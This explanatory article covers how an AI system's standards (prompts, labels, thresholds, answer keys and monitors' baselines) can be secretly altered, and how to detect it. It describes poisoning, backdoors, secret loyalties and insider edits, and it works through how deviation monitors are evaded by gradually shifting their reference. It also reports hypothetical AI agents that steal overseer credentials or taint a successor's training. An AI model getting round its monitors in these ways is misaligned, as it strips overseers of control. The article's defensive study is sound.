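# Tampering with an AI system's objective or reference data, and how to detect it

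## What an AI system is judged against, and who can change it

Most AI systems now in use learn from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a chatbot or a fraud detector, developers show a model many examples, score its output and adjust it until the scores are good. They then give it written instructions, test it and monitor it in use. At each stage, someone compares the system with a reference, such as a set of correct answers, a policy or a record of how it behaved last month.

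A *standard* is any goal, rule or criterion that people use to train, instruct or judge an AI system. *Reference data* are the stored examples, labels, answer keys and records of normal behaviour that express a standard. Standards and reference data are kept in files, and anyone who can access a file may be able to edit it. A *captured standard* is one that someone has altered without the right to do so, and that everyone else still treats as valid. A system built on a captured standard can serve the attacker's purpose and still pass every test its owners run, because the tests compare it with the altered file.

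### One system from training to use

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' messages and sorts them into routine questions, complaints and reports of fraud. It starts from a large language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word from a large amount of text. Developers commonly turn such a model into an assistant in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these stages for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The model first learns to imitate a fairly small set of good answers. People then compare answers and record which is better, and each judgement is called a *preference label*. The developers use these labels to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers, and then use its scores to train the assistant. There are few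 comparisons relative to the internet text used to train the original language model, but they shape how the assistant treats everybody, which makes them an attractive target.

The bank adds its own standards. Staff label past messages as complaints or fraud reports, using a definition of each, and set a threshold, the score above which a message goes to the fraud team. For questions with a right answer, such as the fee on a transfer, the bank can use a *verifier*, a program or model that marks outputs right or wrong during training or testing. Before release, testers run the assistant on a test set with an answer key. Once the assistant is in use, the bank's software puts a system prompt, a set of written instructions, before each customer's message. A monitor compares the assistant's behaviour each week with a record of normal behaviour and raises an alarm if, for example, the share of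 messages going to the fraud team falls too far.

The table lists these standards. The middle columns give typical answers, and the last column lists the questions readers would have to answer for their own systems.

| Standard | Who can normally edit it | What happens if someone changes it | To write down for your own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and policies | Product and policy staff; engineers who deploy the software | The system follows the new text at once, with every user | Who can publish new text alone? Where is the approved version? |
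| Class definitions and thresholds | Policy staff (definitions); analysts and engineers (numbers) | The system treats the same cases differently, though the model is the same | Which settings hold the numbers? Who approved the present ones? |
| Training labels | Annotators, data suppliers, data engineers | After retraining, the system gives wrong answers, in general or on a few chosen cases | Who made each batch? Who can overwrite it later? |
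| Preference labels | Paid raters; staff who merge the data; users, where their ratings count | After retraining, the system leans towards the answers that the false labels favour | How many people judged each pair? Do users' ratings feed in? |
| Reward model | The training team, or a supplier | The system learns whatever earns the altered score | Which version is in use? Who can replace it? |
| Verifiers | Engineers who maintain the marking code; whoever picks the judging model | In training, the system learns to produce wrong outputs that pass; in testing, it gets credit for them | Who can change the code, or the judge's instructions? |
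| Test sets and answer keys | The evaluation team, contractors, publishers of public tests | The system behaves as before, but a bad version passes or a good one fails | Who can read the key? Who can "correct" it? |
| Record of normal behaviour | Operations staff; often the monitoring software, which updates it from recent data | The system behaves as before, and the monitor stays silent about whatever the new record includes | How often does it update, and from what? Who can reset it? |

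The rows differ in how long the damage lasts. If the bank finds an altered prompt, it can restore the old text, and the assistant should return to its earlier behaviour. Restoring altered labels repairs the file but not a model that has already trained on the false ones. A change to the answer key may leave the model unchanged and mislead only the people who decide whether to release it.

The second column needs to list more than accounts, because people without access to the system can also change the standard. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of them from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, mapped who sends what to the people overseeing an AI system. In their map, an external advisory board with no privileges in the system provides the guidelines on what overseers should do and aim for. Somebody could therefore change the standard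 by misleading or bribing such a board.

Attackers can also sometimes change the reference data without editing it directly. Detectors that guard industrial plants often retrain on data from the plant's operation, because its signals drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that it misses the real attack later.

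### Telling a captured standard from other failures

In *prompt injection*, a customer might type a message designed to override the assistant's instructions. This works because the software joins untrusted text to trusted instructions in a single stream. In an *evasion attack*, somebody slightly alters an image or a message so that a classifier gets it wrong. Both attacks rely on malicious input while the system is in use. They leave the bank's prompt, labels and thresholds unchanged, so an integrity check on those files would not detect either attack.

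Standards are harder to tell apart from inputs once a system reads documents or keeps a memory. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out that a compromise can persist in an agent's conversation history and cached responses and spread to later interactions and other agents. A workable test is how the system uses the altered text. If the assistant looks up the bank's refund policy in it, the attacker has altered a standard. A stranger's web page that the assistant reads is an input, however much harm it does.

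Theft differs from tampering because a thief who copies a model, or reconstructs it by sending it many queries, doesn't change the owner's version or the standards it is judged against. But Vassilev and colleagues note that such extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who knows a model's inner workings can design better ones.

A standard that its owners wrote badly is the hardest case to distinguish from a captured one. If the bank rewards its assistant for closing complaints quickly, the assistant may learn to close them unresolved, which would harm customers much as a captured standard would. But the owners approved that rule, so an integrity check would rightly pass, and the remedy is to write a better rule. The resemblance helps attackers, because an engineer who finds a captured threshold may well take it for a colleague's mistake. Only a record of who approved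 which value, and when, can show which it is.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), availability (keeping a system running when people need it) and integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply all three to AI in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Stealing a model breaks confidentiality, flooding a data centre with traffic breaks availability, and a secret or unauthorised change to the model, its training data or the surrounding infrastructure breaks integrity. They think integrity gets the least care of the three. Companies prevent outages because they lose revenue when systems are down, and the research organisation RAND has published a defensive framework for keeping models secret,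 but no equivalent existed for integrity when Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report.

An *integrity check* tests whether a standard is the one its owners approved. Such checks often use a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The hash changes if any part of the file changes. Checks also often use a *digital signature*, which proves that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model that is answering users with the hash of the approved model.

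They divide attacks on integrity into two kinds. *Sabotage* makes the model less capable, less reliable or wasteful of computing power, while *subversion* makes it work for someone else. The usual method for either is *poisoning*, which means adding or altering training data so that the system learns what the attacker wants. They regard sabotage as relatively easy to notice, because a damaged model does worse on benchmarks, but an attacker who can also rewrite the benchmarks' answer key can hide the drop.

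They consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of subversion, since evaluators can find it by questioning the model repeatedly on political topics, though people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is harder to find because it may not appear during testing. Their examples are a coding assistant that introduces subtle flaws only when it detects government software, and a drone that fails to engage targets carrying a certain marking.

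They consider the sophisticated secret loyalty the gravest case, in which a model schemes on an attacker's behalf across many situations and without a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the abilities this requires, but might soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, appears to contradict them by claiming that developers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these escape audits which look only at outputs. Much of the difference is in the definition. The paper counts any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users, and a model can do that without scheming.

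### The NIST taxonomy

NIST first issued its taxonomy as voluntary guidelines in January 2024, and the current edition dates from March 2025. It separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each group, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers may aim to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, extract private information or, for generative systems, bypass restrictions on misuse. Their capabilities range from sending queries, which is the least demanding, to controlling the documents a system reads, to controlling its training data, its source code or the model itself.

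A reader who wants to protect a standard should know two things about this scheme. It uses "integrity" more broadly than Banerjee and Aarne do. An integrity violation is any attack that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and to the attacker's liking, so prompt injection and evasion count even though no standard has changed. In another respect the taxonomy is narrower than it looks. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. Its index has classes for poisoned data and poisoned models, but none for an edited policy, a compromised verifier or a rewritten answer key. Someone who logs in with a stolen password and raises the bank's fraud threshold has exploited no statistical weakness. A team that used the index as its checklist would examine its training data closely and could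 overlook half the rows in the table above. (The index also contains an error on its first page, according to a note of June 2025 on the NIST page for Vassilev and colleagues.)

The categories do not match sabotage and subversion either. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of the plant detector as an availability attack, alongside attacks that degrade a model in general, although a detector that lets the attacker's signals through is plainly doing what the attacker wants.

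### Attackers by access

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers mostly by who they are: nation-states, which they think are the most likely to try, then insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. Sorting them by what they can access is more useful to someone protecting a standard, because a state may gain access in several ways.

An outside contributor has no account in the system, but anyone can publish a web page or code that a developer later collects for training. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories, and users could get past the safety restrictions of DeepSeek's R1 model after it trained on that text. They also cite Anthropic's finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that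 make up a model). Where a company trains on users' ratings, outsiders can coax bad answers out of the system and then rate them highly. Outsiders cannot control or predict whether their material will survive the developer's filters or have the effect they want, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray".

A paid annotator has legitimate access to write labels, usually for only one batch of items, and the effect of those labels depends on how many other people label the same items. Suppliers can have a wider effect because they may provide the labelled data, the test set or the whole starting model, and the buyer sees the product but not how the supplier made it. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which backdoors in a purchased model survived further training by the buyer.

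Most of the data from the later stages of training is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. With that access, they can also study the filters and write records that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne add that an insider could replace the filter with a weaker one, the model with a poisoned copy, or the system prompt with another. (Somebody altered the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.) *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the model specification or constitution, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Overseers are insiders too. Ditz and colleagues consider that they could be bribed or coerced, and observe that an overseer who can edit the logs can hide what they did. In another LessWrong post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, the writer expects several states to have covert insiders at the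 leading AI companies by the time those companies have automated their research.

An owner who secretly changes the standard is a hard case for the idea of capture, because an owner seems to have every right to change it. That right, however, comes from the approval process and from what the company has told its users and regulators. A chief executive who has an engineer slip in a hidden preference, instead of changing the policy openly, has therefore captured the policy. A company without a written process will struggle to tell this from a legitimate change. Banerjee and Aarne think executives face weaker checks than other insiders because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need and influence the internal review. For that reason, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, also on LessWrong, recommends that access to the training pipeline never rest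 on trust alone, even for executives. Outside evidence of such a change is hard to interpret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A secret instruction could explain that behaviour, but so could an unintended habit picked up in training.

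The last attacker is the AI system itself. Ditz and colleagues describe an agent that uses poorly secured tools to obtain an overseer's credentials and then acts as the overseer, bypassing oversight altogether. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. They doubted that the models of the time were capable of this, but AI companies already use models to write their code, which gives the models an opportunity. A model with the more ordinary job of generating training data or judging the next model's answers is in the same position as a paid annotator, but works at a far larger scale. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its loyalties through the data it writes. The second column of the table should therefore name every model that can change a standard, as well as the people who can.

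## Why monitoring for deviation misses a changed standard

*Deviation monitoring* means raising an alarm when a system's behaviour differs from a standard by more than a set amount. The bank's weekly check on its assistant is an example, as are many detectors that protect computer networks and industrial plants. Such a monitor can catch a system that breaks down or is tricked into misbehaving, because the behaviour changes while the standard stays the same. If an attacker changes the standard as well, the monitor may not raise an alarm.

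### The general argument

Let R be the standard, b the system's behaviour and d(b, R) the distance between them. The owners can measure distance however they like, for instance as a number of wrong answers or a difference between percentages. The monitor has a threshold t and raises an alarm when

d(b, R) > t.

Suppose an attacker replaces the reference file R with R′. The developers then use R′ to train or instruct the system, so its new behaviour, b′, complies with R′ but may be far from R. The monitor also reads R′, so the deviation it computes, d(b′, R′), is close to zero and it raises no alarm.

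A better measure of distance or a lower threshold would not help. Two banks could have the same written policy, R′, approved by the policy team at one bank and written by an attacker at the other. If both banks' assistants comply with the policy, their monitors receive identical inputs, so any rule that raises an alarm at the attacked bank also raises one at the honest bank. To tell the banks apart, a monitor needs information that the attacker did not control. This could be a stored copy of R, a signed record of who approved the change, or observations from people who judge the system by something other than the altered file, such as the users who publicly noticed the changes to Grok.

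The argument applies only to the standard that the monitor uses. Suppose somebody raises the bank's fraud threshold in one jump, and the share of messages going to the fraud team falls from 5% to 2%. The monitor compares this with its record of normal weeks, which nobody has touched, and raises an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must change the record too. They could edit it directly. Many monitors also update their record from recent behaviour, and an attacker can use those updates to change it gradually.

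### Moving the reference a little at a time

Suppose the bank's monitor starts with a normal share of 5% and raises an alarm if a week's share is more than one percentage point below normal. After each week without an alarm, it recalculates the normal share, giving the new week one-tenth of the weight. An attacker who can adjust the fraud threshold keeps the share exactly one point below normal every week. The monitor never raises an alarm, and the normal share falls by a tenth of a point each week. After 20 weeks, the recorded normal share is 3% and the actual share is 2.1%. If customers are reporting as much fraud as before, more than half of their reports no longer reach the fraud team.

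In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how fast this kind of attack can proceed. Their detector represents each item, such as a request to a website, as a point in space. It averages the n points it currently treats as normal to find their centre, and flags any new point further from the centre than a fixed radius, r. It then adds any point it accepts to the average. The attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious request that now lies outside the radius. He can send new data but cannot edit or delete what the detector has stored. Kloft and Laskov also assume he knows where the centre is, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute roughly the same average.

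With a single point, the attacker can pull the centre furthest toward his target by placing the point in the target's direction at distance r from the centre, the largest distance the detector accepts. How far he can move the centre by repeating this depends on how much past data the detector keeps and how much legitimate data arrives in the meantime.

Take first a detector with a memory of fixed size, which gives each new point a weight of 1/n. A point at distance r pulls the centre by r/n. The region of accepted points moves with the centre, so the next point can sit on the new edge and pull by another r/n. After i points, the displacement measured in radii is

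i/n.

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs 2,000 accepted points to move the centre two radii. By then the old and new regions of normal data barely touch, and no point has raised an alarm. Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker's progress stays proportional to i whether the detector makes room by discarding its oldest stored point or a random one. Progress was also linear in their simulations when the detector discarded the stored point most similar to the new one, which they had thought might protect it by keeping the memory varied. With many-dimensional data, the attacker moved the centre faster under this rule than against the simple average.

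If the detector forgets nothing, each new point counts for less than the one before. The k-th attack point has a weight of 1/(n + k), so the total displacement in radii is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Nelson and Joseph first proved a bound of this kind in 2006. Setting the logarithm equal to 2 gives i = n(e² − 1), so with n = 1,000 the attacker needs about 6,389 points to move the centre two radii. Moving it five radii takes about 147,400 points, compared with 5,000 under a fixed window. Keeping every point helps much less over short distances. A shift of 0.18 radii takes about 197 points if the detector keeps everything and 180 under a fixed window. Keeping every point also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose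 of updating it.

Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that he supplies a fraction v, and that the rest is honest data scattered around the original centre. Let D be the present displacement in radii, and assume a fixed memory. With probability v the next point is the attacker's and pushes the centre outwards by 1/n. With probability 1 − v it is honest and, on average, pulls the centre back by D/n. The expected change is therefore

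v/n − (1 − v)D/n,

which is zero when D = v/(1 − v). The further the centre has moved, the harder honest data pull it back, so the expected displacement approaches this limit and never passes it. At v = 5% the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, however long the attacker continues. This is an average, and a single run can stray past it, though the variation shrinks as the memory grows.

Kloft and Laskov tested the limit with 2,950 real web requests and attacks from 20 classes produced by a standard penetration-testing tool. These attacks lay quite close to normal traffic, so the attacker had to move the centre by only 0.058 to 0.179 radii. According to the formula, that requires control of about 5.5% to 15% of the traffic (they summarise the range as 5 to 20%). For one exploit, the formula predicted that 15.2% would be enough, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded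 at 16%. The theory therefore seems to predict real attacks well. On a busy website, 15% of all traffic may be more than an attacker can generate.

The bound holds only if honest data keep arriving and the detector accepts them. As the centre moves, the detector starts to reject some honest points, which weakens their pull back towards the start. Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard that monitors the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the safeguard reloads a saved safe state and stops the detector from learning for a while. With a threshold of 0.5%, which they found practical, their bound for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises from 0.053 to about 0.058 radii. That is almost exactly the distance of the easiest attack they tested, so the guarantee has little margin.

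The bank's monitor is much more vulnerable than the website. All its data come from one assistant, so an attacker who controls the assistant's settings controls every weekly figure. In effect, v is 100% and the displacement has no limit.

### Detectors that retrain on a plant's own data

Tampering is harder to hide in industrial plants, because sensor readings depend on one another through physical laws. If a tank's inflow is high and its outflow is low, its level should rise. A false level reading can therefore look wrong even when the number is within its normal range.

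Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied detectors for a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Each detector was an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses recent readings and then reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error suggests the readings do not fit normal operation. The detector retrained periodically, but only on readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker controlled the readings of one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. He aimed, for example, to make a full tank overflow by reporting a low water level. He first fed the detector readings that moved gradually from normal values towards the false ones.

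Kravchik and Shabtai took ten attacks from the plant's public dataset and tried to hide them from the detector by poisoning it. None succeeded until they made the attacks smaller. Four then did, although one of these was small enough to go undetected without any poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other. They concluded that this sort of detector resists poisoning better than image or malware classifiers do, perhaps because the physical relationships between readings make it hard for the network to learn something false about one sensor alone.

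The same researchers, working with Battista Biggio, soon had much more success with poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested seven attacks on the plant's water-level sensors. When the detector examined very short sequences of readings, their simpler poisoning method hid all seven, in several cases after a single poisoned sample. With longer sequences it still hid six. In the earlier paper, modelling four related sensors had blocked two of these successful attacks, and the new detectors modelled the same four. However, the later experiment also scaled the data differently and recreated the attacks on top of normal readings, because the true readings during the original attacks were unknown. It is hard to say which change mattered most, but the claim that modelling related sensors prevents poisoning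 no longer looks safe.

Both papers report obstacles for the attacker. On artificial signals, large attacks often required more poisoned data than the detector's whole training set. Given unlimited time, the attacker could make the detector accept nearly any false signal, but Kravchik and colleagues point out that natural changes in the plant would overwrite the poison and that an operator might notice a long campaign. They also found that lower thresholds and longer sequences made poisoning harder, and that longer sequences reduced accuracy only slightly. Two detectors running side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, were harder to poison than either alone. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples to defeat the first detector, five to defeat the second and 62 to defeat the pair.

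These defences slow the attacker down, but the general argument still holds because each detector learns what is normal from data that the attacker supplies. The delay is useful if somebody checks the detector against independent data before the attack is complete.

### Attack data inside the record of normal behaviour

An attacker may not need patience if he can put attack data directly into the files from which a detector learns what is normal. An engineer can also do this by accident if he exports old plant data and labels the hours of a past attack as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors, using data from the same Singapore plant. Each detector was meant to learn only from normal readings. The researchers contaminated this training data in three ways: they added randomly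 chosen attack readings, added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, or added random noise to some of the existing readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set.

They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. The table ranks the detectors by their score after training on clean data and gives the largest drop that any contaminated set caused.

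| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a sequence of readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles between a reading and its neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
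| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal components | Error after reducing readings to their main patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
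| Cluster-based detector | Distance from groups of similar readings | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre that ignores extreme values | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The LSTM autoencoder, the best detector after clean training, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 when randomly chosen attack readings equal to only 1% of the training set were added. The nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to about 0.335 under the same contamination. This is probably because it scores a reading by the distance to its fifth-closest neighbour in the training data, so five similar attack readings there are enough to make the next one look normal. Results barely changed for detectors that summarise the whole dataset, such as the histograms, because a few bad readings have little effect on the summary.

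The last column alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector. The isolation forest lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attacks even after clean training. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal components and the one-class SVM as a compromise, for this plant and these settings. Their advice applies only to contamination that nobody has tailored to the detector. They cite a 2009 study in which Rubinstein and colleagues distorted detectors based on principal components by shifting what the detectors had learned as normal. Noise did little damage, but the experiment tried only one strength of it, and an attacker is more likely to push readings steadily in one direction than to scatter them at random.

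After each contamination of the training data, Ozbek and colleagues reset the detector's alarm threshold using clean, labelled validation data, then measured its score on an equally clean test set. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic, since a fault that corrupts a plant's training data could easily corrupt its validation data too. They could see the damage because the attacker did not control the test set. If an owner drew both training and test data from one contaminated archive, some attack readings in the test set would be labelled as normal, and the detector would be scored as correct for ignoring them.

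### A monitor for AI agents that trusts its policies

The same problem with written standards now affects monitors for AI agents (systems that use tools and act for their users). *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby et al., 2026) describes one such monitor, developed at Microsoft. The concern is that an agent can do something outside its job even when it stays within its permissions and receives no recognisable attack. For example, a travel assistant might use its legitimate access to email for a purpose unrelated to travel.

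Copty and colleagues use a language model to turn the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration (including the system prompt) into an *intent profile*. This is a structured summary of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. A monitor then compares the agent's actions with the profile. They define *intent drift* as any run with at least one action inconsistent with the profile, so their method is deviation monitoring with the profile as R.

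The profile helped in two tests. In the first, on 887 synthetic interactions, a classifier sorted requests into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious. Its average F1 across the four classes was 45% with the original documents and 79% with the profile instead. The second test used more than 10,000 recorded agent runs, some of which contained successful attacks. A monitor with the profile ranked a successful attack above another run about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for an existing monitor that checks actions against the user's request.

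But Copty and colleagues assume that the policies, role descriptions and configurations are authentic. Their attacker can send any request or use prompt injection, but cannot modify the policies, the configuration, how the profile is extracted or the monitor. They state this assumption openly, and it is reasonable for a study of hostile inputs, but their results therefore don't cover a standard that an attacker has changed.

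Suppose an attacker changes the organisation's policy so that the travel assistant may send customer records to an outside address. The extraction step would write the new permission into the profile, and the monitor would then classify the transfers as consistent with it. An accurate extractor makes this worse because it reliably copies the false permission. When documents conflict, the organisation's policy overrides the role description and the configuration, so a legitimate restriction in either of those might not stop the transfers.

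Until somebody extracts the profile again, the old one records the policy as it was before the attack, so the monitor could flag the transfers. Copty and colleagues recommend extracting the profile again whenever the agent's configuration or policies change, which makes sense for ordinary maintenance. But if the organisation automates that step, the attacker's edit will trigger a new extraction, which will hide the edit from the monitor.

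### Comparing with a frozen copy

The obvious reply is to keep the old profile, or any other standard, where the attacker cannot change it. This is a *trusted copy*. Call it R₀. For many measures of distance, going directly from one point to another is never longer than making a detour, which gives

d(b′, R₀) ≥ d(R₀, R′) − d(b′, R′).

If the system complies closely with the altered standard R′, the last term is near zero. Its behaviour is then about as far from the trusted copy as R′ is, and the monitor raises an alarm if that distance exceeds the threshold. Changing the standard gradually no longer helps the attacker, because the trusted copy stays fixed. If the bank in the earlier example kept its original figure of 5% and added an alarm for any week more than two percentage points below it, the attacker would set off the alarm in week 12.

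Deviation monitoring can catch a changed standard if the attacker cannot alter its reference. Protecting the reference requires hashes, signatures and change control. Even then, monitoring misses any change that keeps behaviour within the threshold, and it may miss a backdoor until the trigger appears.

Comparing answers with an old copy of the standard can cause false alarms, because the inequality holds whoever changed the standard. When the bank's policy team properly changes the refund rules, every correct answer under the new rules departs from the old copy. Physical systems also change without anyone deciding to change them. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two datasets recorded at different times in one plant, where natural drift was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless. False alarms can also help an attacker. Kloft and Laskov mention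 attackers who send junk data until the operators lose patience and switch the detector off.

Their own safeguard lies between a frozen reference and a moving one. Before learning from new data, the detector stores them for a while, for example 24 hours, and estimates how many false alarms it would raise. The detector can therefore adapt, and its owners can return to a saved safe state if the rate is too high. However, the false-alarm rate rises only if there are honest data for the shifted detector to reject. In the bank's case, where the attacker controls every figure, the rate would stay at zero.

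For standards that people write, such as policies and thresholds, an owner can do better by replacing the trusted copy only as part of an approved change. The monitor then compares behaviour with the latest approved version, and a legitimate change causes false alarms only if somebody forgets to update the copy. Approval becomes the weak point, because if staff routinely clear alarms by approving the system's current behaviour as the new standard, they will gradually write the attacker's changes into the trusted copy.

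## Changes to written instructions, policies and thresholds

Changes to written instructions and settings take effect the next time the system runs, because it rereads them each time. Poisoned training data has no effect until the developer trains on it. Instructions and settings are also easy to edit, so they are the obvious target for an insider who wants to act quickly.

### How one edit changes a running system

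Each time a customer writes, the bank's software combines the system prompt, any stored information about the customer and the new message into one text for the model to read. An edit to the system prompt therefore affects every customer who writes after it, without retraining or any change to the model's parameters.

Written instructions alone can change a product considerably. *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, by the software developer Simon Willison, describes how OpenAI used custom system instructions to create ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it. Willison also quotes a notice that Anthropic put in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about events after the model's training data ended. Unless the model searched the web, the notice would be its only source of information about those events, and it would have no way to detect a false notice.

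The prompt file may be only part of the instructions. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes extracts from Grok's prompt, which is a template with conditions. The lines about searching the web are omitted if a setting disables search, and the lines about memory appear only if another setting enables memory. Somebody could therefore change the instructions Grok receives by changing a setting, without editing the prompt file.

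A classifier that works from a written policy also depends on text. Suppose the bank gives a language model a definition of fraud to use in sorting messages. If someone narrows the definition to exclude payments that the customer approved, messages from people who were tricked into paying a swindler will go to the routine queue. An allow-list, which exempts named people or accounts from a rule, is even easier to abuse because the attacker only has to add a name. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) describes filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons. It reserves the right to answer such questions for some vetted users, so whoever keeps the list of those users controls part of the safeguard.

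Agents can take instructions from outside the system prompt. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, can pursue a goal over many steps. Willison found that this feature relies mainly on two text files, which the software adds automatically at the end of a turn. He also found that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, fetched documentation from a website when users asked about its own features. Some agents also write notes to a stored memory and read them in later sessions. Protecting only the system prompt leaves all of these sources open to tampering.

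### Moving a threshold

A changed number is harder to notice than a changed instruction. Suppose the bank's classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and messages scoring 0.80 or more go to the fraud team. The bank receives 100,000 messages in a week. The scores for each kind of message follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Reports of fake invoices score lower than reports of stolen cards because they read much like ordinary questions about payments. Somebody then raises the threshold to 0.84.

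| Kind of message | Number | Mean score (standard deviation) | Sent to fraud team at 0.80 | Sent to fraud team at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about fraud | 95,100 | 0.50 (0.10) | 128 | 32 |
| Stolen cards and passwords | 4,600 | 0.90 (0.02) | 4,600 | 4,594 |
| Fake invoices | 300 | 0.82 (0.01) | 293 | 7 |
| All messages | 100,000 | | 5,021 | 4,633 |

At the old threshold, the classifier makes 135 errors (128 false alarms and 7 missed reports of fake invoices), for an accuracy of 99.87%. At the new threshold, it makes 331 errors, for an accuracy of 99.67%. Accuracy has fallen by a fifth of a percentage point, but the fraud team now receives almost no reports of fake invoices.

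The edit works because the average invoice report's score is two standard deviations above the old threshold and two below the new one. Accuracy hardly changes because these reports are only 0.3% of all messages, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The share of messages going to the fraud team falls from 5.0% to 4.6%, which doesn't trigger a monitor that allows a drop of one point. Whoever made the change could also defend it, because it removes three-quarters of the false alarms.

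Reporting the miss rate for each kind of fraud would expose the edit, because the rate for fake invoices rises from 2% to 98%. But the bank can only calculate that rate if somebody has labelled fake invoices separately. Comparing the number in use with the approved number takes less work and needs no labels.

Companies also use thresholds to decide whether to release a model. xAI's framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a public honesty test. Changing the first threshold to 1 in 10 would not alter the model, but it would allow xAI to release a model that answers twice as many restricted questions.

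Some thresholds are set in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned a user whose conversations, according to reports, had led 12 employees to see an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI did not alert the police, because it judged that the account did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan". Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI then said it had made its criteria for referring cases to the police "more flexible". OpenAI announced this change, and nobody had tampered with the threshold. But the decision not to alert the police depended on the threshold's wording, and without the exact wording before and after the change, nobody outside the company can tell how far the threshold moved.

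### The Grok incidents

The best-documented unauthorised edits to a chatbot's instructions happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left visible, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that Musk was not involved. According to Babuschkin, xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out, though he did not say how long it had been live. In the remarks that Nolan quotes, he promised no new controls and said the system was "working as it should" because open prompts had let users catch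 the problem, but they caught it only after one employee had changed the instructions for everybody.

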